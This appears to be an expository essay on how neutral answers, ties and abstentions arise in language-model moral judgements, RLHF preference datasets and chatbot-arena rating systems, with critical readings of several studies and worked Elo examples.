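### Language models and the coin

Developers who use a language model to advise on moral choices, or to stand in for human respondents, need to know whether it will choose a neutral option when people would. Dickerson and colleagues gave 14 of the kidney questions to a range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered the set 60 times, with its earlier answers kept in the conversation, as a human participant would remember theirs.

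The models almost never chose to flip the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with four other neutral answers: both patients deserve the kidney, neither deserves it, the patients are too similar, or more information is needed. The wording changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed neutral, but neutral answers remained rare, so the low rate isn't specific to coin flips.

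Whether a model could see its earlier replies mattered in a few cases. Without them, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin flip every time on two pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so on one such pair. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, also had an effect. At the highest temperature tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin flip, but much of their output was gibberish.

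Even in the forced version, which had no coin-flip option, the models were more uniform than people. People went against the majority 17.3% of the time, while the models did so 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Asking 60 people, who have different values, is different from asking one model 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using such a system would also ask one model repeatedly, so patients would face that model's spread of answers. That makes the comparison fair for judging a deployed adviser, but it doesn't show that a single person would be less consistent than a model if asked the same question 60 times.

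### Teaching a model when to flip

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on the answers from McElfresh and colleagues' second survey, using 30 of each person's 40 answers for training and 10 for testing. None of the models flipped the coin before training, but all four flipped it often afterwards, and their predictions improved overall. The best of them, Qwen3-14B, matched 45% of human answers before training and 66% after, about as good as a small neural network trained on the same data.

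But the models had learned to flip the coin on different questions than people did. More than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient on more than 75% of the questions where the person had flipped. If people flipped on about 30% of pairs, as in the first survey, about 70% of a model's flips would be misplaced if it flipped at random. The trained models may have done little better than that. A developer who checked only the overall rate of neutral answers would have missed the problem.

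Some of these errors were probably unavoidable. The training examples described the patients but not the person answering, and two people can respond differently to the same pair. A fifth of the survey participants never flipped. From these examples, a model can learn how often people in general flip on a given pair, but it has no information about how inclined a particular person is to flip.

Another experiment gave larger models that information by showing them 20 earlier decisions from one person and asking them to predict the next 20. The examples helped some models and hurt others. With the coin available, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 47% to 54%, while GPT-4o's fell from 48% to 44%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers reached 71%, so the examples contained useful information about the person that the language models didn't extract from the prompt.

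### When models are neutral too often

Other models have the opposite problem on other questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models which of two values should take priority, such as privacy or truthfulness. The models could also answer that both mattered equally or that it depends. The models chose one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. On more detailed dilemmas with the same options, Llama models mostly picked a side, while some small Mistral models were neutral on nearly every one.

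The type of question probably explains part of the contrast with the kidney studies. "It depends" is a sensible reply to a general question about privacy and truthfulness, whereas a kidney question includes all the facts the person is supposed to use. But the detailed dilemmas include facts too, and some models still stayed neutral on them. Saying "it depends" is also less of a commitment than flipping a coin, which settles who gets the kidney. Offering the same models both kinds of neutral answer on the same dilemmas would help separate these explanations.

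Mahajan and colleagues tested whether the values a model endorses in general match its choices in specific dilemmas. They ranked 16 values in both settings and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They dropped all neutral answers before ranking.

Allowing neutral answers to the general questions, but not to the dilemmas, improved agreement for many models. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the model's forced answers about general values had been close to arbitrary, and that dropping them left its firmer priorities. When the models could be neutral in the dilemmas as well, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decided answers were left to give a reliable ranking. A model that is neutral on 90% of the 1,200 general questions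 leaves only 120 answers for ranking 16 values.

So dropping neutral answers can remove noise or most of the data, depending on how many there are. Evaluations should report the neutral rate alongside the final correlation, because the correlation alone doesn't show how many answers were dropped.

In a moral dilemma, nobody can say for certain that a neutral answer is wrong. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoided that difficulty by asking questions about other people's preferences, including some questions that had no answer. For example, a person's ranking of single items may not determine which of two bundles they would prefer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models nearly always favoured the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They usually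 didn't mention that this was an assumption.

Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped unevenly. On questions about incomplete rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at recognizing pairs that the ranking left undecided, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose the new answer even when the ranking settled the question. This is the same error as the misplaced coin flips, in a setting where the correct answer is known.

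Training can teach a model when to give a neutral answer if there is a clear rule for it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied models that could act on their own prediction or hand the decision to a person, in tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. Untrained models differed widely in when they handed decisions over. The smaller of two Qwen models handed over half of its decisions when its accuracy was about 56%, and the larger did so at 81%. The researchers then trained the smaller model on worked examples that compared the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of asking a person. After training, it made the right decision almost every time, including on a film-recommendation task that wasn't in its training data.

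The kidney data record when people chose to flip a coin, but not why. They may have thought the patients were too similar, thought both were too deserving, or felt that the choice wasn't theirs to make. A model trained only on these answers would have to infer the reason to determine which new cases it applies to. Asking people why they flipped the coin would provide better training data.

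## Ties and abstentions in AI preference datasets

An early system for training AI on human comparisons allowed two kinds of neutral answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Paid contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. They could also click "tie" if the clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

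The researchers stored each answer as the share of a win that went to each clip. A preferred clip got the whole win, while a tie gave each clip half, which is one form of balanced labels. If a contractor clicked "can't tell", the researchers left the pair out of the data. (Their paper calls such clips "incomparable", but the button was for confusion, not for incomparability in the philosophers' sense.)

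A tie counts as half a win for each clip, so training on it pulls their scores together. A pair marked "can't tell" is left out, so only other comparisons affect the scores. In a pendulum-balancing task, the researchers told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. Two fallen pendulums are about equally bad, so the reward model should give them similar scores. But a contractor who can't see either pendulum doesn't know which is doing better, and a tie would train the model to score them similarly anyway.

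Abstentions also cause a problem, because the missing pairs are not a random sample. If nobody judged clips with the pendulum out of sight, the reward model's scores for such moments would have to be extrapolated from other clips. The researchers limited the problem by telling contractors that a visible, upright pendulum was better than one they couldn't see. They also asked contractors judging Atari clips not to click "can't tell" unless they were truly confused.

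Instructions also removed some ties. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to move to the right, and if two robots did about equally well, the contractor was told to prefer the one whose centre was higher. The number of ties in a dataset therefore depends on the instructions as well as on the annotators who label the data.

Christiano and colleagues also ran a version in which a program compared clips using the real score. Often neither of two short Atari clips contained any points, and the program labeled these pairs as ties. The researchers noted that ties still gave the reward model a lot of information as long as they were not too common. A model that gave every clip the same score would fit a dataset of only ties.

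### Graded scales

Many later chatbot datasets replaced the two buttons with a scale, on which annotators pick the better response and say how much better it is. For its Llama 2 models, Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the weakest label was "negligibly better or unsure". That label doesn't distinguish a tiny preference from having no idea. Annotators still had to choose one of the two responses, even when they were unsure.

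*Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of these weak labels rose sharply from batch to batch, while strong preferences became rarer. Meta kept improving the models that wrote the responses, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

Annotators for Llama 3 chose from four strengths of preference: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used only the first two for reward modelling and DPO. If near-ties become more common as models improve, a rule like this discards a growing share of the labels.

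Discarding weak preferences can also change which kind of response wins. Suppose 100 annotators compare a short reply with a long one:

| | Prefer the short reply | Prefer the long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly | 10 | 20 |
| Slightly | 50 | 20 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

The short reply wins by 60 to 40 across all labels, but the long reply wins by 20 to 10 if only the strong labels are counted. Using only the strong labels would lead the reward model to favour replies that most people like slightly less, though a developer might defend this because the people who care most prefer the long reply.

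The usual reason for discarding weak labels is that they are noisy. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, object that Meta paid for information and then wasted it. In their own experiment, replacing some of the decided pairs with ties produced a better reward model from the same number of examples. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues cited earlier.)

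*WorldPM* (2025) adds indirect evidence that small differences are useful. It used data from online forums, treating one reply as preferred to another whenever readers had given it a higher score, and it did not pair replies with equal scores. The size of the gap made no difference to performance, even when it was a single vote. But a forum score adds up many readers' votes, so a small gap isn't the same as one annotator's "marginally better".

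HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets from Nvidia, also record how strongly annotators preferred a response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a method for training language models on both datasets that requires a larger gap between the two responses when the annotator's preference was stronger. The paper cites Llama 2 as an earlier system that used preference strength in training. The method covers only pairs with a winner, so it can represent a very weak preference but not the absence of one.

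*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides some of the information missing from the kidney data, because annotators also wrote down why they preferred a response. The researchers used a language model to sort these explanations and found that 90.1% mentioned helpfulness, correctness or similar qualities, and 5.9% mentioned style. The annotators had instructions to focus on substance, so some may have left out reasons they thought the instructions ruled out. Even so, written reasons could help a developer tell whether a weak preference reflects a small factual error or taste.

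Some evaluations still offer separate neutral options. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, let annotators choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge" when checking model outputs. The second label combines a judgment that both responses are bad, which a developer would want to know about, with an abstention that gives no information about their quality.

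### Why annotators click "tie"

The clearest figures on how much annotators differ in their use of ties come from a study of Chinese paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists compare paintings on five criteria, such as composition and brush technique. Each specialist made 3,060 judgements and could call any of them a tie. Tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7% (almost 800 ties) across specialists.

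Experts who used the tie option more agreed less with their panel's consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Laziness doesn't explain the experts' behavior very well, because they were professionals, the software made them look at each pair for at least ten seconds, and their median times were 21 to 28 seconds.

The lower agreement could also come partly from how the rankings were built. The researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking and compared it with the panel's, and an expert with many ties supplies fewer decisions to build a ranking from. Having fewer decisions may not matter much by itself, because when the researchers tested their method on an AI model's judgements, half of all possible pairs gave nearly the same ranking as the full set (a correlation of 0.986). But honest ties should fall mostly on the closest pairs,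 which determine the order of items with similar ranks.

The result is suggestive at best. Zhao and colleagues don't say how strong the relationship was, and with only 15 people, one or two unusual experts could have produced it. An expert who disagrees with the consensus also isn't necessarily wrong. If most of a panel always picks a side, an expert who correctly sees no difference will look unreliable.

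Another way to find out what a tie means is to ask for a choice anyway. Shi, Tjandra and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAM Audio* while testing a system that picks out one sound from a recording. Listeners rated two versions on five-point scales and then had to say which they preferred. They agreed with each other more than when listeners only gave ratings or only stated a preference. The average gap between their ratings of the two versions also grew by about 0.15 points.

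Every listener answered the forced question, even those who had already given the versions different scores. Shi and colleagues worried that if the question appeared only after equal scores, listeners would avoid equal scores to skip it. They didn't test this, but it would follow from the satisficing account.

The gain in agreement suggests that people who give equal ratings often still prefer one option, and that others share that preference, but it doesn't show that the preference matters. In the kidney survey, for example, 90% of those who had to choose picked the same patient on a question where most people would have flipped a coin if they could. The audio design usefully keeps both answers, so an analyst can see that a listener rated two versions equally and which one they chose when required to pick.

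Some ties come from the rating scale itself. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined an AI judge, GPT-5, that scored responses from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of comparisons ended in a tie. The researchers then had the judge directly compare the responses in 3,662 tied pairs where one response was better by their reference standard. It chose one response 97.9% of the time, although it could answer "tie", and was right in 78.5% of cases.

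People may be less able than GPT-5 to find a difference that their scores didn't show. But human ratings on a five-point scale are even coarser, and some researchers convert them into comparisons. When two responses both score 4, the resulting tie is weaker evidence that they are equally good than a tie someone chose after comparing them side by side.

Other evidence suggests that many ties occur because people cannot tell which response is better. The increase in Llama 2's weak labels is what one would expect if annotators noticed that both responses had become good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models in public chatbot votes, rising to 21.1% for nearly even pairs, a pattern that people clicking at random to save time would not produce.

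It doesn't rule out satisficing, however, which should also be more common on close comparisons because they are hard. Meta's later batches also contained longer conversations, which take more effort to judge. A developer could separate the two explanations by mixing in some pairs with a large, obvious difference. An annotator who is merely unable to see small differences should get these right, while one who is saving effort will call some of them ties.

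A statistical method can make a similar check without special pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each annotator answers "tie" when the better response is probably A, probably B or neither. If someone often answers "tie" where others see a winner, the method treats that person's ties as weaker evidence that the responses are equally good. But it infers the right answer from the annotators' own labels, so it has the same weakness as judging the art experts by their panel's consensus.

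### A shared tie and a divided crowd

Annotators can split evenly between two responses even if none of them thinks the two are equally good. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives an example of disagreement from the MultiPref dataset. A user asked for recipes for five blue cocktails. One response went straight to the recipes, and the other began with a friendly introduction. One annotator preferred the first and another preferred the second.

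Averaging makes a shared tie and a divided crowd look alike. Suppose ten annotators compare the cocktail responses, and an analyst counts 1 for the plain response, 0 for the friendly one and 0.5 for a tie:

| Answers from ten people | Average | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ties | 0.5 | Everyone would be happy with either response |
| Five for each response | 0.5 | Either response will disappoint half the users |
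| Two for each response, six ties | 0.5 | Most users don't mind, but a few do |

All three give a reward model the same margin of 0, but a developer should probably treat them differently. In the first case, it makes no difference which response the chatbot gives. In the second, the chatbot could learn each user's taste or ask about it.

Averaged ratings have the same problem. The original release of HelpSteer2 gave only the mean of five annotators' scores, so a 3 could mean that all five chose 3 or that they chose 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. A later release included the individual scores, and Xu and colleagues urge other developers to do the same.

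Liu, Pan and colleagues would accept the averages, because they treat a label as an estimate of how the whole population would divide. "Slightly better" could then mean that 75% of people would prefer the response, and they suggest stating this in the instructions. A tie would mean that people would divide evenly, so ten ties and a five-five split are both evidence of an evenly divided population.

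Their mathematics assumes only that adding finer answers leaves the average unchanged. If 80% of people prefer A when they have to choose, then a scale with a tie might get 60% "better" and 40% "same as", which also averages 0.8 with a tie counted as half. The kidney survey shows that this assumption can fail, since counting each coin flip as half gave 64% instead of 90% on the question mentioned above. Someone who clicks "same as" because they like both cocktail recipes usually isn't predicting what the public would prefer.

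Xu and colleagues treat a tie as a legitimate answer rather than noise. Many ties on a prompt may mean the choice hardly matters, while a sharp split may reveal a conflict of values. They add that some tied options may be incomparable rather than equal, a difference that an analyst loses by recording half a win for each.

Annotators often disagree. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares groups of annotators in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time.

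When two experts disagree, there is no majority, so a rule has to decide the label. For its leaderboard, *Whose Gold?* ranked the possible answers, with A first, B second and a tie last, and used the higher-ranked answer whenever the experts differed. The label was therefore a tie only if both experts chose it. The order matters because B was the more common answer, by 1.78 to 1. Moving ties above B turned many of B's wins into ties and changed the ranking of the six chatbots. The rank correlation fell to 0.467, meaning that 4 of the 15 pairs of chatbots switched order. The mirror-image rule did not disrupt the ranking in this way.

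Huang and colleagues separate ties from disagreement more carefully, but the result is a little odd. They argue that a person who votes for a tie is uncertain or indifferent, not contradicting anyone, so they exclude ties when measuring annotator agreement. Pairs with more agreement then get more weight in training. If the method estimates that the true answer is a tie, it removes the pair, because DPO needs a preferred response in each pair.

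Suppose five equally reliable annotators vote three to two for A. If the method infers that A is better, the pair stays in the training data with at least half the maximum weight, the lowest the formula allows. If all five choose a tie, the pair is dropped. If two choose A and three choose a tie, the method may infer either A or a tie. If it infers A, the pair counts as unanimous because nobody voted for B. Training can therefore push the model towards A when annotators are divided, and possibly more strongly when most are neutral, but the model learns nothing when they all agree that the responses are equal.

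Another approach, selective preference aggregation, ranks one item above another only when a large enough share of people agree. Otherwise it abstains for the group, leaving the pair unranked. If the limit on dissent is 20%, an eight-to-two vote produces a winner but a seven-to-three vote doesn't, whereas ordinary majority voting would record a win in both cases. The method avoids overruling a large minority, but it would also leave two responses unranked if all ten people rated them as tied. A developer therefore still needs the original answers to tell whether people were divided or indifferent.

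Most datasets have too few annotators per pair to distinguish an evenly split population from one with a clear majority. By Lee's formula, a researcher needs about 263 decided votes to have a 90% chance of detecting that 60% of people prefer one response. MultiPref has only four annotators per pair, so a two-two vote could come from either kind of population.

### Labels from people with no preference

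The discussion so far assumes that an annotator who picks a side has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training procedure that uses reward models.) They apply Converse's idea of non-attitudes to AI data and divide annotators' answers into four kinds.

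To see which kinds occur in practice, they looked for people who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots that users scored on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified each one:

| Kind of answer | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference at all | A reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
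| Constructed preference: a judgement put together on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: a mistake or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference: a real view, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

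The greeting illustrates why a neutral option might help. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" gives an annotator little to like or dislike, but the form required a number. An annotator with a "no opinion" box could have ticked it three times and been consistent.

The 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected for their inconsistent scores, not of all labels. The researchers also classified the cases partly by content, counting an answer as a non-attitude if the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency over generic content fell into that group.

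Inconsistency is fairly common in the wider data. Among 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person, 19.9% had scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs. Both figures can be true only if the less consistent half of the annotators supplied no more than about 35% of the pairs, so the higher figure gives a lot of weight to people who rated few of these pairs.

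A second test used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be paraphrases. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a similar request that mentioned maximizing power.

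Four more pairs differed in meaning, so that one prompt should have seemed more harmful. In 7.9% of answers, people rated the wrong prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. Another 65.1% of answers put the prompts in the expected order but counted as "marginally inconsistent" because the ratings were 16 to 30 points apart. That label seems too strict, since people who notice a difference in harm ought to give different ratings.

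The result with the clearest practical importance is that when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the rest. If the inconsistent answers had been random errors around the same average, removing them would have made the estimates noisier without shifting them in one direction.

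The shift doesn't prove that the remaining labels are closer to people's real views. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a rating close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may also select the harshest raters. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, which fits that explanation. Removing people also flips some close majorities by chance, so the 18.6% is best compared with the flip rate when the same number of annotators are removed at random.

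Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, on which annotators probably have stable preferences. They are mainly concerned with judgements about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. They leave open whether filtering the labels would produce a better reward model and how common the problem is in other datasets, few of which contain the repeated items needed to measure it.

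Inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. Personal traits such as demographics and ideology hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of annotator. Consistency checks will also miss some problems. If one person reads "helpful" as informative and another reads it as comforting, each can be consistent while answering a different question.

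Both datasets contain ratings rather than comparisons, so they don't show how many annotators would have clicked "tie" or "can't tell" given the option. A developer could find out by offering both buttons and showing annotators a small share of pairs twice, some days apart. Repeating 5% of the pairs would add about 5% to the cost of labelling. An annotator who sees two responses as equal should choose "tie" both times, while one with no basis for judging could choose "can't tell" instead of picking a winner at random each time.

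## Draws in chatbot comparison votes

A public chatbot arena ranks chatbots using votes from anyone who visits. On the best-known site, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the last two options as meant for unsure visitors, who can also keep chatting until one model seems better. The site, now called Arena, reports more than 82 million votes.

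*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public log of 1,795,852 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters picked a winner in 64.3% of them, "tie" in 18.7% and "both are bad" in 17.0%. Researchers often call any vote without a winner a draw, and by that definition 35.7% of these votes were draws.

Draws were less common in a smaller arena. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran for four days online and at an AI conference, and counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers. Of the 1,291 votes that passed its checks, 12% were ties and 10% were "both are bad". Excluding hurried votes may have lowered the share of draws by removing some satisficing, but the arena also had different models and visitors, which could also explain the difference.

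### How a draw changes the ratings

Chatbot Arena first ranked models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo predicts each player's score from the gap between the two ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the vote, each rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

where a win scores 1, a loss 0 and a draw one half, and K sets how fast ratings move. Suppose a strong model rated 1200 meets a weak one rated 1000, and K is 20. The strong model's expected score is 0.76.

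| Vote | Strong model | Weak model | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model wins | +4.8 | −4.8 | 209.6 |
| Draw | −5.2 | +5.2 | 189.6 |
| Weak model wins | −15.2 | +15.2 | 169.6 |

The draw lowers the strong model's rating by slightly more than a win would have raised it. A draw between two models with the same rating leaves both ratings unchanged.

Counting a draw as half a win affects how far apart the ratings settle over many votes. If the stronger model wins 50 votes in 100, loses 15 and draws 35, it scores 67.5%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 127 points. Ignoring the draws leaves 50 wins out of 65, which corresponds to a gap of about 209 points.

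Chatbot Arena later replaced Elo with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes together, because it gives better estimates. Both methods use the same curve, apart from its scale, to relate rating differences to expected results, and the site continued to count a draw as half a win for each model.

### Do draws mean the models are equal?

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that draws mostly reflect the question. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both get it right, so the draw is no reason to move their ratings closer together.

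The researchers tested this on three datasets from the arena: 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 systems that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that can interpret images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws, which suggests that the draws included "both are bad" votes. For each vote in order, the researchers predicted the result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected scores were close enough.

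They ran each of four rating systems twice, once with the usual updates and once skipping the update after every draw. Both versions still had to predict the draws. The systems were Elo; a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each vote; Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is; and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for matching players on Xbox Live.

| Rating system | Search: correct predictions with and without draw updates | Images: correct predictions with and without draw updates | Average relative gain, all three datasets |
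|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94%, 45.03% | 42.80%, 45.07% | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.28%, 47.29% | 46.96%, 47.46% | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95%, 47.91% | 46.88%, 47.03% | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86%, 46.90% | 47.17%, 47.45% | 0.5% |

Tang and colleagues summarize this as a relative gain of 1% to 3%. That is small in absolute terms, since a 1% relative gain on 47% accuracy is about half a percentage point. But accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from skipping draws in particular.

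Ignoring draws also spreads the ratings out, which changes how often the system predicts a draw. To check for this effect, the researchers varied the cut-off for predicting a draw, and ignoring draws remained better at every cut-off they tried.

Elo gained the most, perhaps because it doesn't track uncertainty, so each draw can shift even a well-established rating. A leaderboard that fits its ratings to all the votes at once may gain less. When Chen and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry ratings with and without draws, the two sets had a correlation of 0.999. Neighbouring models could still swap places, but the overall order barely depends on whether draws are counted.

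### What easy questions do and don't explain

To find out what leads to draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 of the text votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty (the easiest) and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity (the most objective). If 35% of other questions ended in a draw, about 48% of the easiest ones would. Most other ratings made no significant difference, although the most subjective questions produced fewer draws.

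A draw can still be some evidence that two models are closely matched, even if very easy questions often end in draws. The visitor writes the question without knowing which models will answer, so closely matched and lopsided pairs should get similar shares of easy questions. Suppose half of all questions are very easy and end in a draw 48% of the time for any pair. On the rest, closely matched pairs draw 35% of the time and lopsided pairs 20%. Overall, closely matched pairs would draw 41.5% of the time and lopsided pairs 34%.

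A draw gives no information about the gap between two models only if draws are equally likely whatever the gap. Tang and colleagues also have evidence for this, and it matters more to their case than the evidence about easy questions. Across all 106,000 text votes, the gap in ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw. Draws were less common only among the widest tenth of gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

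But there are reasons to expect a flat result even if closeness matters. The arena pairs models of similar strength more often, so the data contain relatively few wide gaps in strength, and errors in the ratings make those gaps harder to measure. Including "both are bad" votes would also weaken the pattern, because two evenly matched models can both be excellent or both terrible. Lee's figures, by contrast, show more ties among nearly even pairs than among pairs in general.

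The evidence therefore supports giving draws less weight than they get when counted as half a win, but it doesn't show that they contain no information about the models. Lee argues that draws can't help a researcher detect which of two models people prefer, since a draw favours neither. That is a good reason to drop them when the researcher only wants to know which model people prefer.

Dropping ties can exaggerate a difference, however, as it did for the council's bus shelter when most residents had no preference. Suppose two versions of a chatbot give nearly identical answers, and 100 votes produce 95 ties, four wins for the new version and one for the old. Counting each tie as half a win puts the new version about 10 rating points ahead. Ignoring the ties leaves only five votes and puts it about 241 points ahead.

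### A separate tie threshold for each pair

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) keep the ties and predict them as a separate outcome. They start from formulas published in 1967 and 1970, which make ties more likely when two chatbots have close scores and use one threshold to set how common ties are overall. A single threshold can't account for two chatbots that tie more often than expected from their scores, perhaps because they write alike.

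Giving every pair its own threshold would solve this, but their data covered 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs, many with few votes. Their factored tie model instead builds each pair's threshold from a contribution by each chatbot:

threshold for A and B = g_A · φ_B + g_B · φ_A

Here g_A is a short list of numbers estimated from chatbot A's votes, and φ_A is a list of the same length that the researchers fix in advance. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results. With ten numbers per chatbot, the model needs 1,290 numbers to set all the thresholds.

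Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of these models to 1,374,996 votes, of which 20.4% were ties. That share is much closer to the share of ordinary ties in Chen and colleagues' log than to its share of all draws, so Ameli and colleagues seem to have excluded "both are bad" votes. If so, the two sides of this dispute are analysing partly different sets of votes.

The paper reports that the new model reduces errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude, or about a hundredfold. Its detailed results show a much smaller improvement. These are the typical errors in the predicted number of ties per pair, with more weight on pairs that had more votes:

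| Tie model, based on the 1967 formula | Error on the votes used for fitting | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Ten numbers per chatbot | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Twenty numbers per chatbot | 16.8 | 66.4 |

The best-fitting version matches the training votes about six times better than a single threshold does, but it has no real advantage on held-out votes because it also fits the noise in the training data. The ten-number version roughly halves the held-out error. That gain comes mainly from pairs with many votes, since a measure that counts every pair equally barely changed, from 3.16 to 3.17.

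A simpler version based on the 1970 formula, with only one number per chatbot, did better on that measure, cutting it from 3.28 to 2.76. It also cut the held-out tie error from 70.0 to 42.7. So some of the variation in ties seems to depend on which chatbots are answering, beyond the gap in their ratings.

This is consistent with the finding that draws are poor evidence about rank. Two chatbots can tie often because they resemble each other, but that doesn't make either one better. Ameli and colleagues found that all versions of their ranking model produced similar rankings, especially at the top. Modelling ties mostly improves predictions of how often people will see a difference.

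### What "both are bad" adds

Early leaderboard code quoted in *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the website Hugging Face, scored "tie" and "both are bad" votes as one half each, even though someone who clicks "tie" may be very happy with both answers. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people compare video games built by AI, still scores both votes this way but discards comparisons that people skip. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people can choose "both good" or "both bad", but the data used for ranking include only wins, losses and ties.

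Merging ties with "both are bad" votes can make models appear to converge when only people's standards have changed. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change in 2024.

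Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that have a winner, and draws rise from 36% to 50% of all votes because people reject both answers more often. If each draw counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's rating lead falls from about 75 points to about 58, even though people who choose between the two prefer it as often as before.

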